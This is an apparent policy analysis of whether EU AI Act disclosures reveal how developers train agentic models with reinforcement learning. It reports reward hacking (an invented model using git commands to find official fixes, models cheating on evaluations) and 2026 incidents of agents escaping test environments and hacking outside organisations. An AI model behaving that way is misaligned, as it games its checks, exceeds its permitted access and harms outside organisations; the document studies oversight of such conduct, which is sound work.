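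Coding sessions are the other recurring clue. Anthropic may train on users' "chats and coding session data" if they allow it, and on data from its employees' use of internal models. OpenAI may train on interactions with Codex. A session with a coding agent can contain the same kind of material as a rollout, but neither company explains whether the model imitated the sessions, made new attempts at the users' requests, or learned only from the surrounding conversation.

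No developer listed a browsing tool among its crawlers. NVIDIA bought search tasks and trained a teacher model for search, so its models may well have read web pages during training, but its crawler entry covers only the bulk collection of text, code, images and video.

### What was rewarded, and how much practice was there?

Microsoft mentions a reward model, and Google and Anthropic refer to preference data, but these all concern judgments of a model's replies. No developer describes how it scored tasks with many steps. NVIDIA names its software-engineering environments but does not say what counted as success in them. Microsoft's phrase "verifiable training signals" is the closest any of the seven summaries comes to describing a programmed test.

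None of the summaries shows how much reinforcement learning took place. The size bands don't show it either, since OpenAI, Anthropic, NVIDIA, Microsoft and MiniMax all selected the largest band for text.

Covering several models in one disclosure makes the question harder still. Google's one summary covers eight named models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's disclosures about types and quantities of data apply to Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". NVIDIA's summary covers models with 30 billion to 550 billion parameters. All eleven of its teacher models have "Ultra" in their names, after the largest model, which came out almost six months after the first Nemotron 3 Nano. The summary does not identify which models learned from them.

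Successive versions of a model can differ mostly in their post-training, so a single summary for the whole family is likely to hide the change that a reader interested in agency would look for. The Lab similarly criticised Google's broad categories for making it hard to tell which data went into which model. It noted that Anthropic and Mistral publish a separate summary for each model. Microsoft does too, and it reports that the coding model's later training differed from the base model's in using more code, more repository and commit data, and synthetic tasks at scale. But it also carried over the base model's trillions of tokens, so readers cannot tell how much data was added.

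### Omissions that are public elsewhere

Trade secrecy does not explain all of these thin answers, because some developers have disclosed more elsewhere. In its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft (2026) lists "reinforcement learning environments and rewards" among the main parts of the process that produced the model. The word "environment" does not appear in the model's EU summary, which Microsoft published ten weeks later. MiniMax's launch announcement for M3 describes a simulator, used in both training and testing, that imitates a developer who clarifies requirements, gives feedback and switches tasks. This is a multi-step environment, but nothing like it appears in the EU summary for M3.

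These companies had advertised the information, so they weren't hiding it. More likely, they read the template as a form about the source and ownership of content and saw no reason to mention environments in it. Standard compliance language, reused from one summary to the next, may also explain some of the omissions. Secrecy remains a possible motive for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the summaries alone don't show which explanation is right.

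### How the AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries

The Lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues designed most of the method before they had any summaries to test it on. They divided the template's fields into 242 checks, which they call metrics. For example, they split the box for a provider's name and contact details into one check for the name and another for the contact. An evaluator marks each check as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and the more important checks carry more weight. A second person verifies the marks.

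Each check falls under one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score. Optional fields count the same as mandatory ones, to reward developers who fill them in. Fields that don't apply are excluded from the calculation. The resulting percentages are converted to letter grades from A+ to F.

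Of the first five documents, the Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models received the highest grades, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 document received the lowest, a D and an F. By December the Lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. The highest grades still went mainly to small European developers that publish their models openly, such as Pleias and OpenLLM France. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI received a grade above C+ on either measure.

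These grades are a poor guide to whether a developer has disclosed agentic training. The usefulness grade measures how well a disclosure serves people who want to exercise legal rights, above all over their copyright works and personal data. The transparency score depends on the template's fields, none of which is about reinforcement learning. Bria AI, which earned an A for usefulness in January, had relatively little to disclose because its model was trained only on licensed data.

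The comparison of individual grades bears this out. Microsoft's coding summary, with its account of rollouts and a reward model, has a C+ and a C. So does MiniMax's, in which the company never mentions reinforcement learning. Anthropic, which does mention it, has a C and a D+ for Claude Opus 5, slightly below OpenAI's C+ and D+ for GPT-6 Astra. NVIDIA has the best grades of the group, a B and a C+, but it also named far more datasets and source models than the others, which is what the checks reward. (The Lab has not yet graded MAI-Thinking-1.)

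The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the evaluation page for Anthropic's summary, explains the marks of 56.45% and 48.92%. The evaluators objected that Anthropic describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They also objected that it doesn't list the services that supplied user data or the models that generated synthetic data, and that it gives little detail on how it handles people's requests about their rights. These criticisms are fair under the Act, but none concerns what the model practised doing, and Anthropic could address them all without mentioning environments.

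A developer can gain from saying less. The Lab doesn't score inapplicable fields, so a developer that answers "No" under section 2.6 can't lose marks for a poor description there, unless the evaluators have reason to think the answer is wrong.

### The AI Office's scrutiny

According to the Lab's tracker, Euractiv has reported that the AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied, and non-compliant providers risk fines. Euractiv's 7 August story, "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures", drew on the Lab's assessment. The Lab has also been sharing its findings directly with the Office.

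Providers have mostly responded by publishing something. The Lab considers much of it box-ticking, and its average grades in August were about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues wrote to the four developers behind the first summaries, but only the Swiss team had replied by the time they finished their paper. The team accepted the problems they identified and promised to take them into account in its next summary.

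If the Office demands corrections, it will probably start with the items the template explicitly requires. In August the Lab complained that no provider had named the websites it crawled, that most hadn't stated which version of Common Crawl they used, and that some, including Mistral, had left out the names of their crawlers. Three days later NVIDIA named two domains, github.com and youtube.com, for a family of models trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. An official could show that such an entry is incomplete by comparing it with the template, and a fuller entry would help rightsholders.

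The Office would have to decide that environments or rollouts are training content before it could require providers to describe them. NVIDIA's summary would help it make that case. NVIDIA described its environments in a single sentence, so it is hard for other providers to argue that such a description is outside the scope of section 2.6 or an unreasonable burden.

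## The technical documentation EU regulators can request

The EU AI Act's other main disclosure about training is the technical documentation required by Article 53(1)(a). It must include how the provider trained and tested its model, and the provider must supply it if the AI Office or a national authority asks. Whether a rollout counts as "content" matters less here, because the documentation covers the training process as well as the data. The public does not see it, so a provider could describe its environments in full without revealing anything to competitors. Trade secrecy is therefore a much weaker reason to give little detail here than in the public summary.

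### Two sets of documents

Providers must prepare two sets of documents, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The first is for the AI Office and the national competent authorities that each EU country appoints to enforce the Act. It must contain at least the information listed in Annex XI, and the provider supplies it only on request. The second, under Article 53(1)(b), is for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and contain at least the information listed in Annex XII.

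Point 2(b) of *Annex XI* matters most for agentic training. It covers the design of the training process, "including training methodologies and techniques", the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For reinforcement learning, that last phrase, read literally, covers the third of the four questions, what the training rewarded. Point 2(d) adds computing resources, training time and "other relevant details related to the training", which is broad enough to cover almost any fact about an environment.

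Annex XII entitles downstream providers to know the type and origin of the training data and how it was curated, but not the training method or its aim.

Another section of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk and covers testing, alignment and fine-tuning. Providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice handle those items under its Safety and Security chapter, separately from the documentation described here.

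### The Model Documentation Form

Annex XI lists headings but doesn't specify how much to write under each. For that, providers can turn to the Code, a voluntary document they may sign to demonstrate compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, the part of the Code whose working group Oliver and Bommasani led, contains three measures. They require signatories to write the documentation by the time they release a model, supply it to those entitled to it, and keep it accurate and secure. Annex XI also binds providers that don't sign, and they must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

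Signatories must also update the documentation when the model changes and keep old versions until ten years after release. This could help reveal agentic training. If a developer trained a released model for another month on software repairs, an official could request the documentation from before and after and compare the two.

The chapter's appendix contains the *Model Documentation Form*, which signatories may use to keep their documentation in one place. Marks beside each item show who may receive it. The AI Office and national authorities receive their items only on request, while downstream providers should receive theirs without asking.

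| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design specifications of the training process (400 words recommended) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decision rationale (200 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Training time | In days, and in days of processor use | As a range, such as 1 to 3 months | No |
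| Training compute | To two significant figures | To the order of magnitude | No |
| Type and origin of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider cleaned and processed data (300 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses (200 words) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Agentic training would appear in the top two rows. Under "design specifications of the training process", the provider describes the main stages, the techniques, the key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. Under "decision rationale", it explains how and why it made those choices. Six hundred words is plenty for this, since NVIDIA named its environments in about fifty words in a public summary.

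But the drafters' sample answer, about 80 words long, describes a chatbot. In it, the developer trains the model to predict the next word in a large corpus, then post-trains it "on a dataset of human preferences" to align it with human values and make it more useful in responding to prompts. The sample includes no tasks, tools or environments. It is only an illustration, but a compliance officer filling in the form for a coding agent will probably look at it first, and could fairly conclude that one sentence on post-training is enough.

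The numerical fields reveal even less. The provider chooses the unit for the amount of data, and the suggested ones are tokens, documents, images, and hours or frames of video. It could choose to count rollouts, but if it converts them to tokens, they hardly affect the total. NVIDIA's 25 trillion tokens of pre-training text come to 2.5 × 10^13 at two significant figures, and that figure would not change until the company added about 500 billion more tokens. If one attempt at a software repair takes 50,000 tokens, which is only a guess at a typical length, NVIDIA could add nearly ten million attempts without changing the figure.

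Training compute is likewise reported as a single total, with no split between pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The next field is more promising because, until the Commission sets an official measurement method, providers must use it to explain how they measured or estimated that total. If a provider wrote "we included the processors that generated rollouts", that would at least confirm that training used rollouts.

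The boxes for the origin of data use the definitions in the public summary template, so it is unclear here too where rollouts belong. The field on how the provider obtained its data is less restrictive. It covers the models and methods used to generate synthetic data, and the methods and resources used to annotate data. Human-written scoring guides fit easily under annotation, and a provider acting in good faith could describe its environments there too.

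### Two truthful answers

Suppose that the developer of the spreadsheet-repairing model reaches the "design specifications" field. Both of the answers below are invented, and both are true of the same model. The first one reveals very little:

> We train a transformer in two stages. First it learns to predict the next token in a large corpus of text and code. We then post-train it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and better at reasoning and a wide range of tasks, including coding. We set the learning rate and other parameters by experiment.

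The second takes about twice as many words, still less than a third of the recommended length:

> After pre-training, we fine-tuned the model on 40,000 transcripts of successful software repairs. We then ran reinforcement learning for 31 days, which used 18% of all training compute. Seven in ten rollouts were software repairs. For these, the model worked in a sandbox with a shell, a file editor and a submit command, usually for 20 to 60 turns. An attempt scored 1 if every hidden test passed and 0 otherwise. We did not score the quality of the code. Another two in ten rollouts were web research tasks, in which the model used a search tool and a second model scored its work against written guides. The rest were mathematics problems with one answer. We blocked two git commands after the model used them to find the official repairs.

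An official who read the first answer would learn only that the developer used reinforcement learning. The second answers all four questions and includes a warning about reward hacking.

The second answer clearly complies, and the first arguably does too. The form requires "a general description", and the first answer gives one by naming the stages and the techniques. It also isn't much shorter than the sample. Even Annex XI is less strict than it looks, because the words "detailed description" at the top of point 2 apply to the elements of the model, while the provider must give "relevant information" about the development process.

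The developer's answer is weakest on what the model is designed to optimise for. "More helpful" describes the result the developer hoped for, but the training optimised a score from hidden tests. In the sample answer, the developer names its training signal, the dataset of human preferences, so by the drafters' standard this developer should name its signal too. Annex XI also applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which gives a frontier company less excuse for a brief answer than a small one. Oliver and Bommasani also include a recital in which signatories recognise that they may have to take account of technological developments if the information is to keep serving its purpose. Agentic training seems like a good example, although the recital adds that this doesn't take signatories beyond their existing commitments.

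The first answer therefore probably describes the reward too vaguely but is adequate otherwise. The developer could easily fix it by writing "reinforcement learning on coding and reasoning tasks with automatically checked answers", which would be about as specific as the sample and hard to fault. The official would still not know that the model had spent a month working through 30-step tasks with a shell, because neither Annex XI nor the form mentions the length of tasks or the use of tools in training.

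### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts some open-source models from the documentation duties to regulators and downstream providers. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and information on its architecture and use. The provider must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

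The information that a provider must publish in exchange does not cover the training process. A small company could release a capable open coding agent without ever recording for a regulator what it had rewarded the model for. Anyone with the weights could run the model and watch it repair software, but the weights do not contain the scoring rule. This gap may matter less in practice, because some of the fullest accounts of agentic training, including those by NVIDIA and by Song and colleagues, come from teams that choose to publish their methods.

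### Who may pass the information on

Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, covers everything that regulators obtain under Article 53. Recipients must respect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, and must protect what they receive against cyberattack. An official who learned that a developer rewarded its model only for passing tests could use that to supervise the company, but could not publish it if it was a trade secret.

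The rule applies even when the Commission takes action against a company. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets it obtains for a case and lets it invite companies to mark the parts of a decision they consider confidential. As a narrow exception, a company facing a fine can have named outside lawyers and technical experts read the full file, including documents from other companies, but they may not tell their client what those documents contain.

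Oliver and Bommasani encourage signatories to consider publishing their documentation in whole or in part. Nothing obliges them to.

Downstream providers can request more than the form gives them if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their own product, and a signatory must normally reply within 14 days. A firm building a tool that repairs software unattended could fairly argue that it needs to know about the hidden tests, since a model trained with them might write repairs that pass tests but are otherwise poor. But the model provider can protect its trade secrets here too. It could warn the firm about this limitation without disclosing the scoring rule.

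### What the AI Office can do about a vague answer

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to request information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Models released before 2 August 2025, however, come under supervision only in August 2027, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025).

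For agentic training, the most useful power is the request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask for the documentation "or any additional information" that it needs to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines. The notes to the form limit requests to items that are "strictly necessary" for the Office's tasks at the time. That limit is unlikely to matter much, because Oliver and Bommasani allow for requests for additional information and a voluntary code can't narrow a power that the Act confers.

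The Office also would not need to suspect wrongdoing to ask what a provider's reinforcement learning rewarded. Annex XI requires providers to document what the model is designed to optimise for, so an official who asks this is checking compliance with Article 53.

Under *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu), a provider risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently ignores a request or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is the same as for an inadequate training summary. A vague answer is fairly safe when the request is for the whole form, but it would be clearly incomplete as a reply to a specific question about rewards and tools, and so could draw a fine.

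Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of enforcement, since the Office can't judge compliance without knowing what models can do and how developers trained them. RGPD's *Article 92* shows that the Office can go further and evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The implementing regulation allows the Office to access the source code and weights, and to get the same level of access the provider gives its own employees.

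That access is to the model and may not extend to its training environments. An environment is a separate program, and a developer could argue that it falls outside "the elements of the general-purpose AI model" that the Commission may examine. Testing also shows how a model behaves now, and it is often impossible to infer its past training from that behavior. A model that learned by imitation and one that learned by reinforcement learning might both fix the spreadsheet bug in 30 calls. An evaluation could show that a model cheats on tests, but the Office would have to ask the developer whether training had rewarded cheating.

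The AI Office has limited staff to make these requests. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, published in 2026 before the enforcement powers began, reported that 40 people there worked on AI safety. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf. The AI Office has also opened a secure whistleblower tool. An employee who knew that the documentation left out a month of software practice could report it there, so the Office would know what to ask about.

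### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", which undersold them in the view of Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55 to assess and reduce those risks.

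Most of what the public knows about the questions comes from Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days after the requests went out, she said the Commission had asked certain developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the training summary, how they comply with copyright rules. The recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

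None of those subjects is the training method. The copyright requests come closest, but they are about where data came from and whether its owners had objected. This is weak evidence that the Office has not asked about reinforcement learning, since Virkkunen gave only a summary and the additional questions under Article 55 could easily touch on it. But it suggests that agentic training was not a priority in the first round.

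There is no sign yet of a penalty. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. According to Euractiv, a company that does not reply can expect a second request and risks a fine for not replying only after that.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests more directly to agents, reporting that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews account, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office sent the requests after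 finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. She had listed the same subjects in August, so Euronews may have been describing the same requests.

When an agent breaks out of a test to finish its task, a regulator would want to know what its training had rewarded. According to public accounts, the Office instead asked about containment and oversight. It might also have had trouble requesting the technical documentation, since Euronews noted doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Providers must have the documentation ready when they place a model on the EU market, so there may be nothing on file for a model still in testing.

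### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed neither Article 53 nor the power to request information in Article 91. The European Commission's online edition of the Act flags every passage that the Omnibus added or altered, and Article 91 has no flags. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on the information site euaiact.com, counts eleven changes and concludes that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the main changes are later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited uses and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office.

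CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is one such system. The officials who supervise it can therefore also request the training documentation for its underlying model.

Article 53(6) empowers the Commission to amend Annexes XI and XII as the technology develops, so without new legislation it could also add a line on reinforcement learning environments, their tools and their scoring rules.

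### The four questions

The documentation should reliably show whether a provider used reinforcement learning, because the provider would have little defence for leaving a main training technique out of an answer about "training methodologies and techniques".

The documentation need not show whether the training tasks involved using tools over many steps. The field on suitable products might mention "autonomous systems", one of the form's own examples, and downstream providers would see that too. But that field describes what customers may build with the model, so a developer could write the same about a model that was never trained in a sandbox.

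The documentation improves most on the public summary in its coverage of the reward, for which the summary has no field. A careful provider would name the hidden tests, but a reluctant one could follow the sample answer and name only a general kind of signal.

The amount of agentic training disappears into the totals for data, time and compute, unless the provider volunteers a breakdown.

The AI Office could close all of these gaps with a single request under Article 91. It would have to ask for a list of the environments, the tools in each, the usual number of turns, the scoring rules and the share of compute, and a provider that gave an evasive reply would risk a fine. The AI Office would then know how the provider had trained its agent, but Article 78 would prevent it from publishing the trade secrets in the reply.

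## EU safety reports for models with systemic risk

The AI Office has to ask for a provider's technical documentation, but most of the leading developers have agreed to send it a safety report, called a Model Report, for the most capable models by the day each one goes on the EU market. In this report, the developer has to describe its tests of the finished model in detail but can describe its training method briefly. An official could therefore learn how well a model repairs software on its own but almost nothing about the month of training that taught it to do so.

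### How a model enters the class

The extra duties apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

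The word "cumulative" suggests that practice in environments counts towards the total along with pre-training. Suppose that a developer has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of supervised fine-tuning and then spends 18% of the final total on reinforcement learning. The total comes to about 1.1 × 10^25, so the model would enter the class partway through learning to repair software. (This assumes that the developer counts the computing that produced the rollouts.)

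Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that the model doesn't present systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission decides. Recital 112, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, notes that developers allocate compute in advance, so they can often predict that they will cross the threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification includes the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate. This is the earliest notice that EU regulators get, but it consists mostly of the compute estimate. A frontier developer whose pre-training alone passes the threshold could file it before choosing any training environments.

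A developer could also make a strong agent with far less than 10^25 FLOP, for example by training it on transcripts from a stronger model, and the presumption would not cover it. The Commission can still designate such a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which include the number of parameters, training compute, the number of users, and evaluations of the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions autonomy and tools.

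Those words come close to describing an agent, but an official could apply them by testing what the model can do now, without learning how it was trained. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class, but Article 52 does not require the list to mention training.

### What goes into a Model Report

Model Reports come from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the voluntary code that also contains the Model Documentation Form. Independent experts drafted the code, and Yoshua Bengio, lead author of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, headed one of the chapter's working groups. Several parts of a Model Report bear on agentic training.

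| Part of the report | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Development | A "high-level description" of how it developed the model, including training method and data, and how these differ from its other models on the market |
| Behaviour | A high-level description of capabilities, propensities (the model's tendencies) and affordances (its circumstances, such as access to tools) |
| Use | How people have used the model and are likely to, including to develop other models |
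| Intended behaviour | The principles the model should follow, how it should rank them, what it should refuse, and its system prompt |
| Tests | All evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with the tasks and scoring, and at least five random samples from each evaluation |
| Safeguards | All safety mitigations and their limitations |
| Next six months | A high-level description of the techniques and assets for developing the model further |
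| Changes in the risk landscape | Developments that matter for managing systemic risk, such as reasoning that people find harder to read |

Under the first row, a developer can't leave out its training method, because the chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. The comparison with other models may be more informative than the description itself. If post-training is the main change since the last release, a truthful account of that change would often describe reinforcement learning.

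The row on the next six months has no equivalent in the public summary or the Model Documentation Form. "Assets" is vague, but it would cover newly bought environments. An official with two successive reports could compare the developer's plans with what it did, although the drafters accept that plans may change.

The developer sends all this to the AI Office without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Article 78 again stops the Office from publishing trade secrets.

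### Loss of control

Every signatory must assess four risks for every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its sources can include misalignment with human intent, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking, which resemble the dangers that Bengio and colleagues trace to reinforcement learning.

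An appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk. The capabilities include operating autonomously, planning over long horizons, evading human oversight and using tools. The propensities include "goal-pursuing", and the affordances include access to tools and the level of human oversight. Most of these would apply to a model that works through 30 tool calls unattended.

The listed sources of risk include no training method. The list is open-ended, so a developer could add one, and the drafters' definition of risk modelling gives it a reason to. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to specify the pathways by which a risk might come about, and it is hard to explain convincingly how training could lead a model to resist correction without discussing what the training rewarded. But a developer could start the pathway later, with a released model misreading an instruction, and so model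 a risk without discussing training.

The rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable also favour measurement. Signatories normally set risk tiers, which must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". They may also include propensities. A company could therefore use a benchmark to place its model in an autonomy tier.

### Must the developer explain where the autonomy came from?

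If the developer of the spreadsheet-repairing model gave it another month of practice in sandboxes and released the result as a new version, the Development part of its report could read: "We post-trained this version with additional reinforcement learning, mainly on coding tasks, using public, licensed and synthetic data." This invented sentence includes the method, the data and the main difference from the last version, but leaves out the shells, the hidden tests and the 20 to 60 turns.

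One high-level sentence on how the model became autonomous would probably be enough. The strongest argument against this comes from the chapter's recitals, in which signatories recognise that the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk and that they should read the text in light of its purpose. If the model is risky because it is autonomous, one sentence seems too little. But the drafters wrote "high-level" here and "detailed" elsewhere. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into products, its evaluations and its safety mitigations in case the AI Office requests them, but this requirement does not cover training for capability.

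The Tests part of the report would be much more detailed. If the developer measured autonomy with 500 real software issues, it would have to describe the tasks, how it scored them, what tools and prompts it used to get the model's best performance, and how the scores compared with any human results it had. It would also attach at least five complete attempts chosen at random. So the official would see the scoring rule for the test but not necessarily the one for the training, even if the two were identical.

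The sample attempts could still reveal something about training, because a model that had learned to look up official repairs in a project's history might do so during the evaluation too. But if the model cheated in 2% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of five samples would show it is $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 10%. The AI Office may ask for more samples, and with 100 the chance rises to about 87%. The developer must also include any attempt that materially informs the understanding of a systemic risk, so it should not leave out a bad one that it has noticed.

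The developer in the earlier example blocked two git commands during training after the model used them to cheat. This change belongs in the report, along with its limitations, if the developer classified it as a safety mitigation, but no part of the report specifically covers repairs to a training environment. The drafters' example of a limitation is that training on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to spot. A developer that had trained its model not to cheat would have to discuss that possibility, which would reveal a little about its reinforcement learning.

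The "Intended behaviour" part could even mislead readers. A developer might truthfully specify that the model should write clear, well-engineered code, although its training rewarded only passing tests. Nobody is required to compare the specification with what the training rewarded.

### When the reports arrive

Signatories must give the AI Office access to the report by the time they place the model on the market. The Office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the company sends an interim report at once. The interim report covers the reasons for proceeding and any changes in the risk landscape. The description of the training is among the parts that can come later, so the Office might first read about a new agent's training three weeks after the public started using the agent.

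The chapter deals with agentic training more directly in its rules on updating reports. A signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because the model's capabilities have changed materially "through further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". If it changes the model deliberately and releases the change, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before the release. The extra month of software practice could therefore trigger an updated report, with a changelog explaining how and why the report had changed. For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a better model is less than a month away, or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

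The update has to explain why the risks are still acceptable. The changelog might include an entry such as "we revised the autonomy results after further post-training", which would give the Office a reason to ask more questions.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company may use an agent to write its own software for months before selling the agent, or may never sell it. Whether the company must submit a Model Report in the meantime depends on whether the model counts as placed on the market.

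According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act covers a model used internally if its use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) allows an exception for a model that a company builds into its own system for purely internal purposes, unless the model has systemic risk. On that reading, the Act covers a frontier agent that helps to run the company even if no customer uses it.

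The company could argue in two ways that it doesn't have to file a report. First, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and an AI lab can describe most of its work as research. Second, it could argue that an agent working only for engineers in San Francisco has not reached the EU market. The Commission's guidance doesn't bind the courts, so the question is open. The case for a report is strongest when a company's ordinary products depend on the agent, and weak when the agent only runs experiments.

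The chapter partly makes up for this once a company has released a model. Signatories must describe the versions of a model that are on the market "and/or used". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any later development by the original provider, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. An internal version built from the same pre-training run as the public one would therefore belong in the public model's report, even if it had received far more agentic training. This would not cover an internal model from a new pre-training run, because it would not be a version of any released model.

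### Signatories and the rest

The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. PPC Land reported that Meta declined to sign. The list had no Chinese developers.

Companies that don't sign the Code still have duties under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. They must also show the Commission that their alternative to the Code is adequate. The Article does not require them to write a Model Report or describe their training method. They would disclose that method mainly through the documentation that the AI Office requests.

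The Article gives an official one possible basis for asking about agentic training. It requires providers to assess risks "including their sources", and it covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. A reward that an agent can earn by cheating is arguably such a source. Providers that have not signed the Code must also supply whatever information Annex XI requires on alignment and fine-tuning for models in this class, whereas the Code's equivalent list covers architecture, integration, evaluations and mitigations. On paper, Meta might therefore have to give a fuller account of its fine-tuning than OpenAI, because Meta has not signed the Code.

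### What the public sees

Signatories publish a summary of each Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security measures, but it doesn't have to include the report's description of how the company trained the model. The company may remove sensitive commercial information, and it needn't publish anything for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed. A published summary might therefore state that the company judged the risk of loss of control acceptable without disclosing that it trained the model to work autonomously.

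Signatories also write a Safety and Security Framework, the standing policy behind the individual reports, and publish a summary of it under the same condition. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, for the Code. In its framework, a company must define its risk tiers, outline the safeguards for each, estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and say who is responsible. The framework shows the level of capability at which the company will act, but it need not cover the training that produces the capability. The company must reassess its framework at least once a year, and sooner if a change in how it develops models could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. A large shift towards agentic training might qualify, but the company decides whether it does.

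### The questions about escaped agents

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 tested these arrangements. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on an evaluation. Their behaviour resembles, on a much larger scale, that of a coding model looking up the official fix, but the resemblance doesn't prove that training had rewarded it.

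Signatories to the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning, or suspecting with reasonable likelihood, that their model was involved. Later reports must include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs and "the factors that contributed to their generation", including at least the inputs and any safeguards that failed. If the developer traced the behaviour back to a scoring rule that rewarded cheating, that rule would be such a factor. The reporting commitment also covers a model's whole life, including development before release, which weakens any objection that the model was only in testing.

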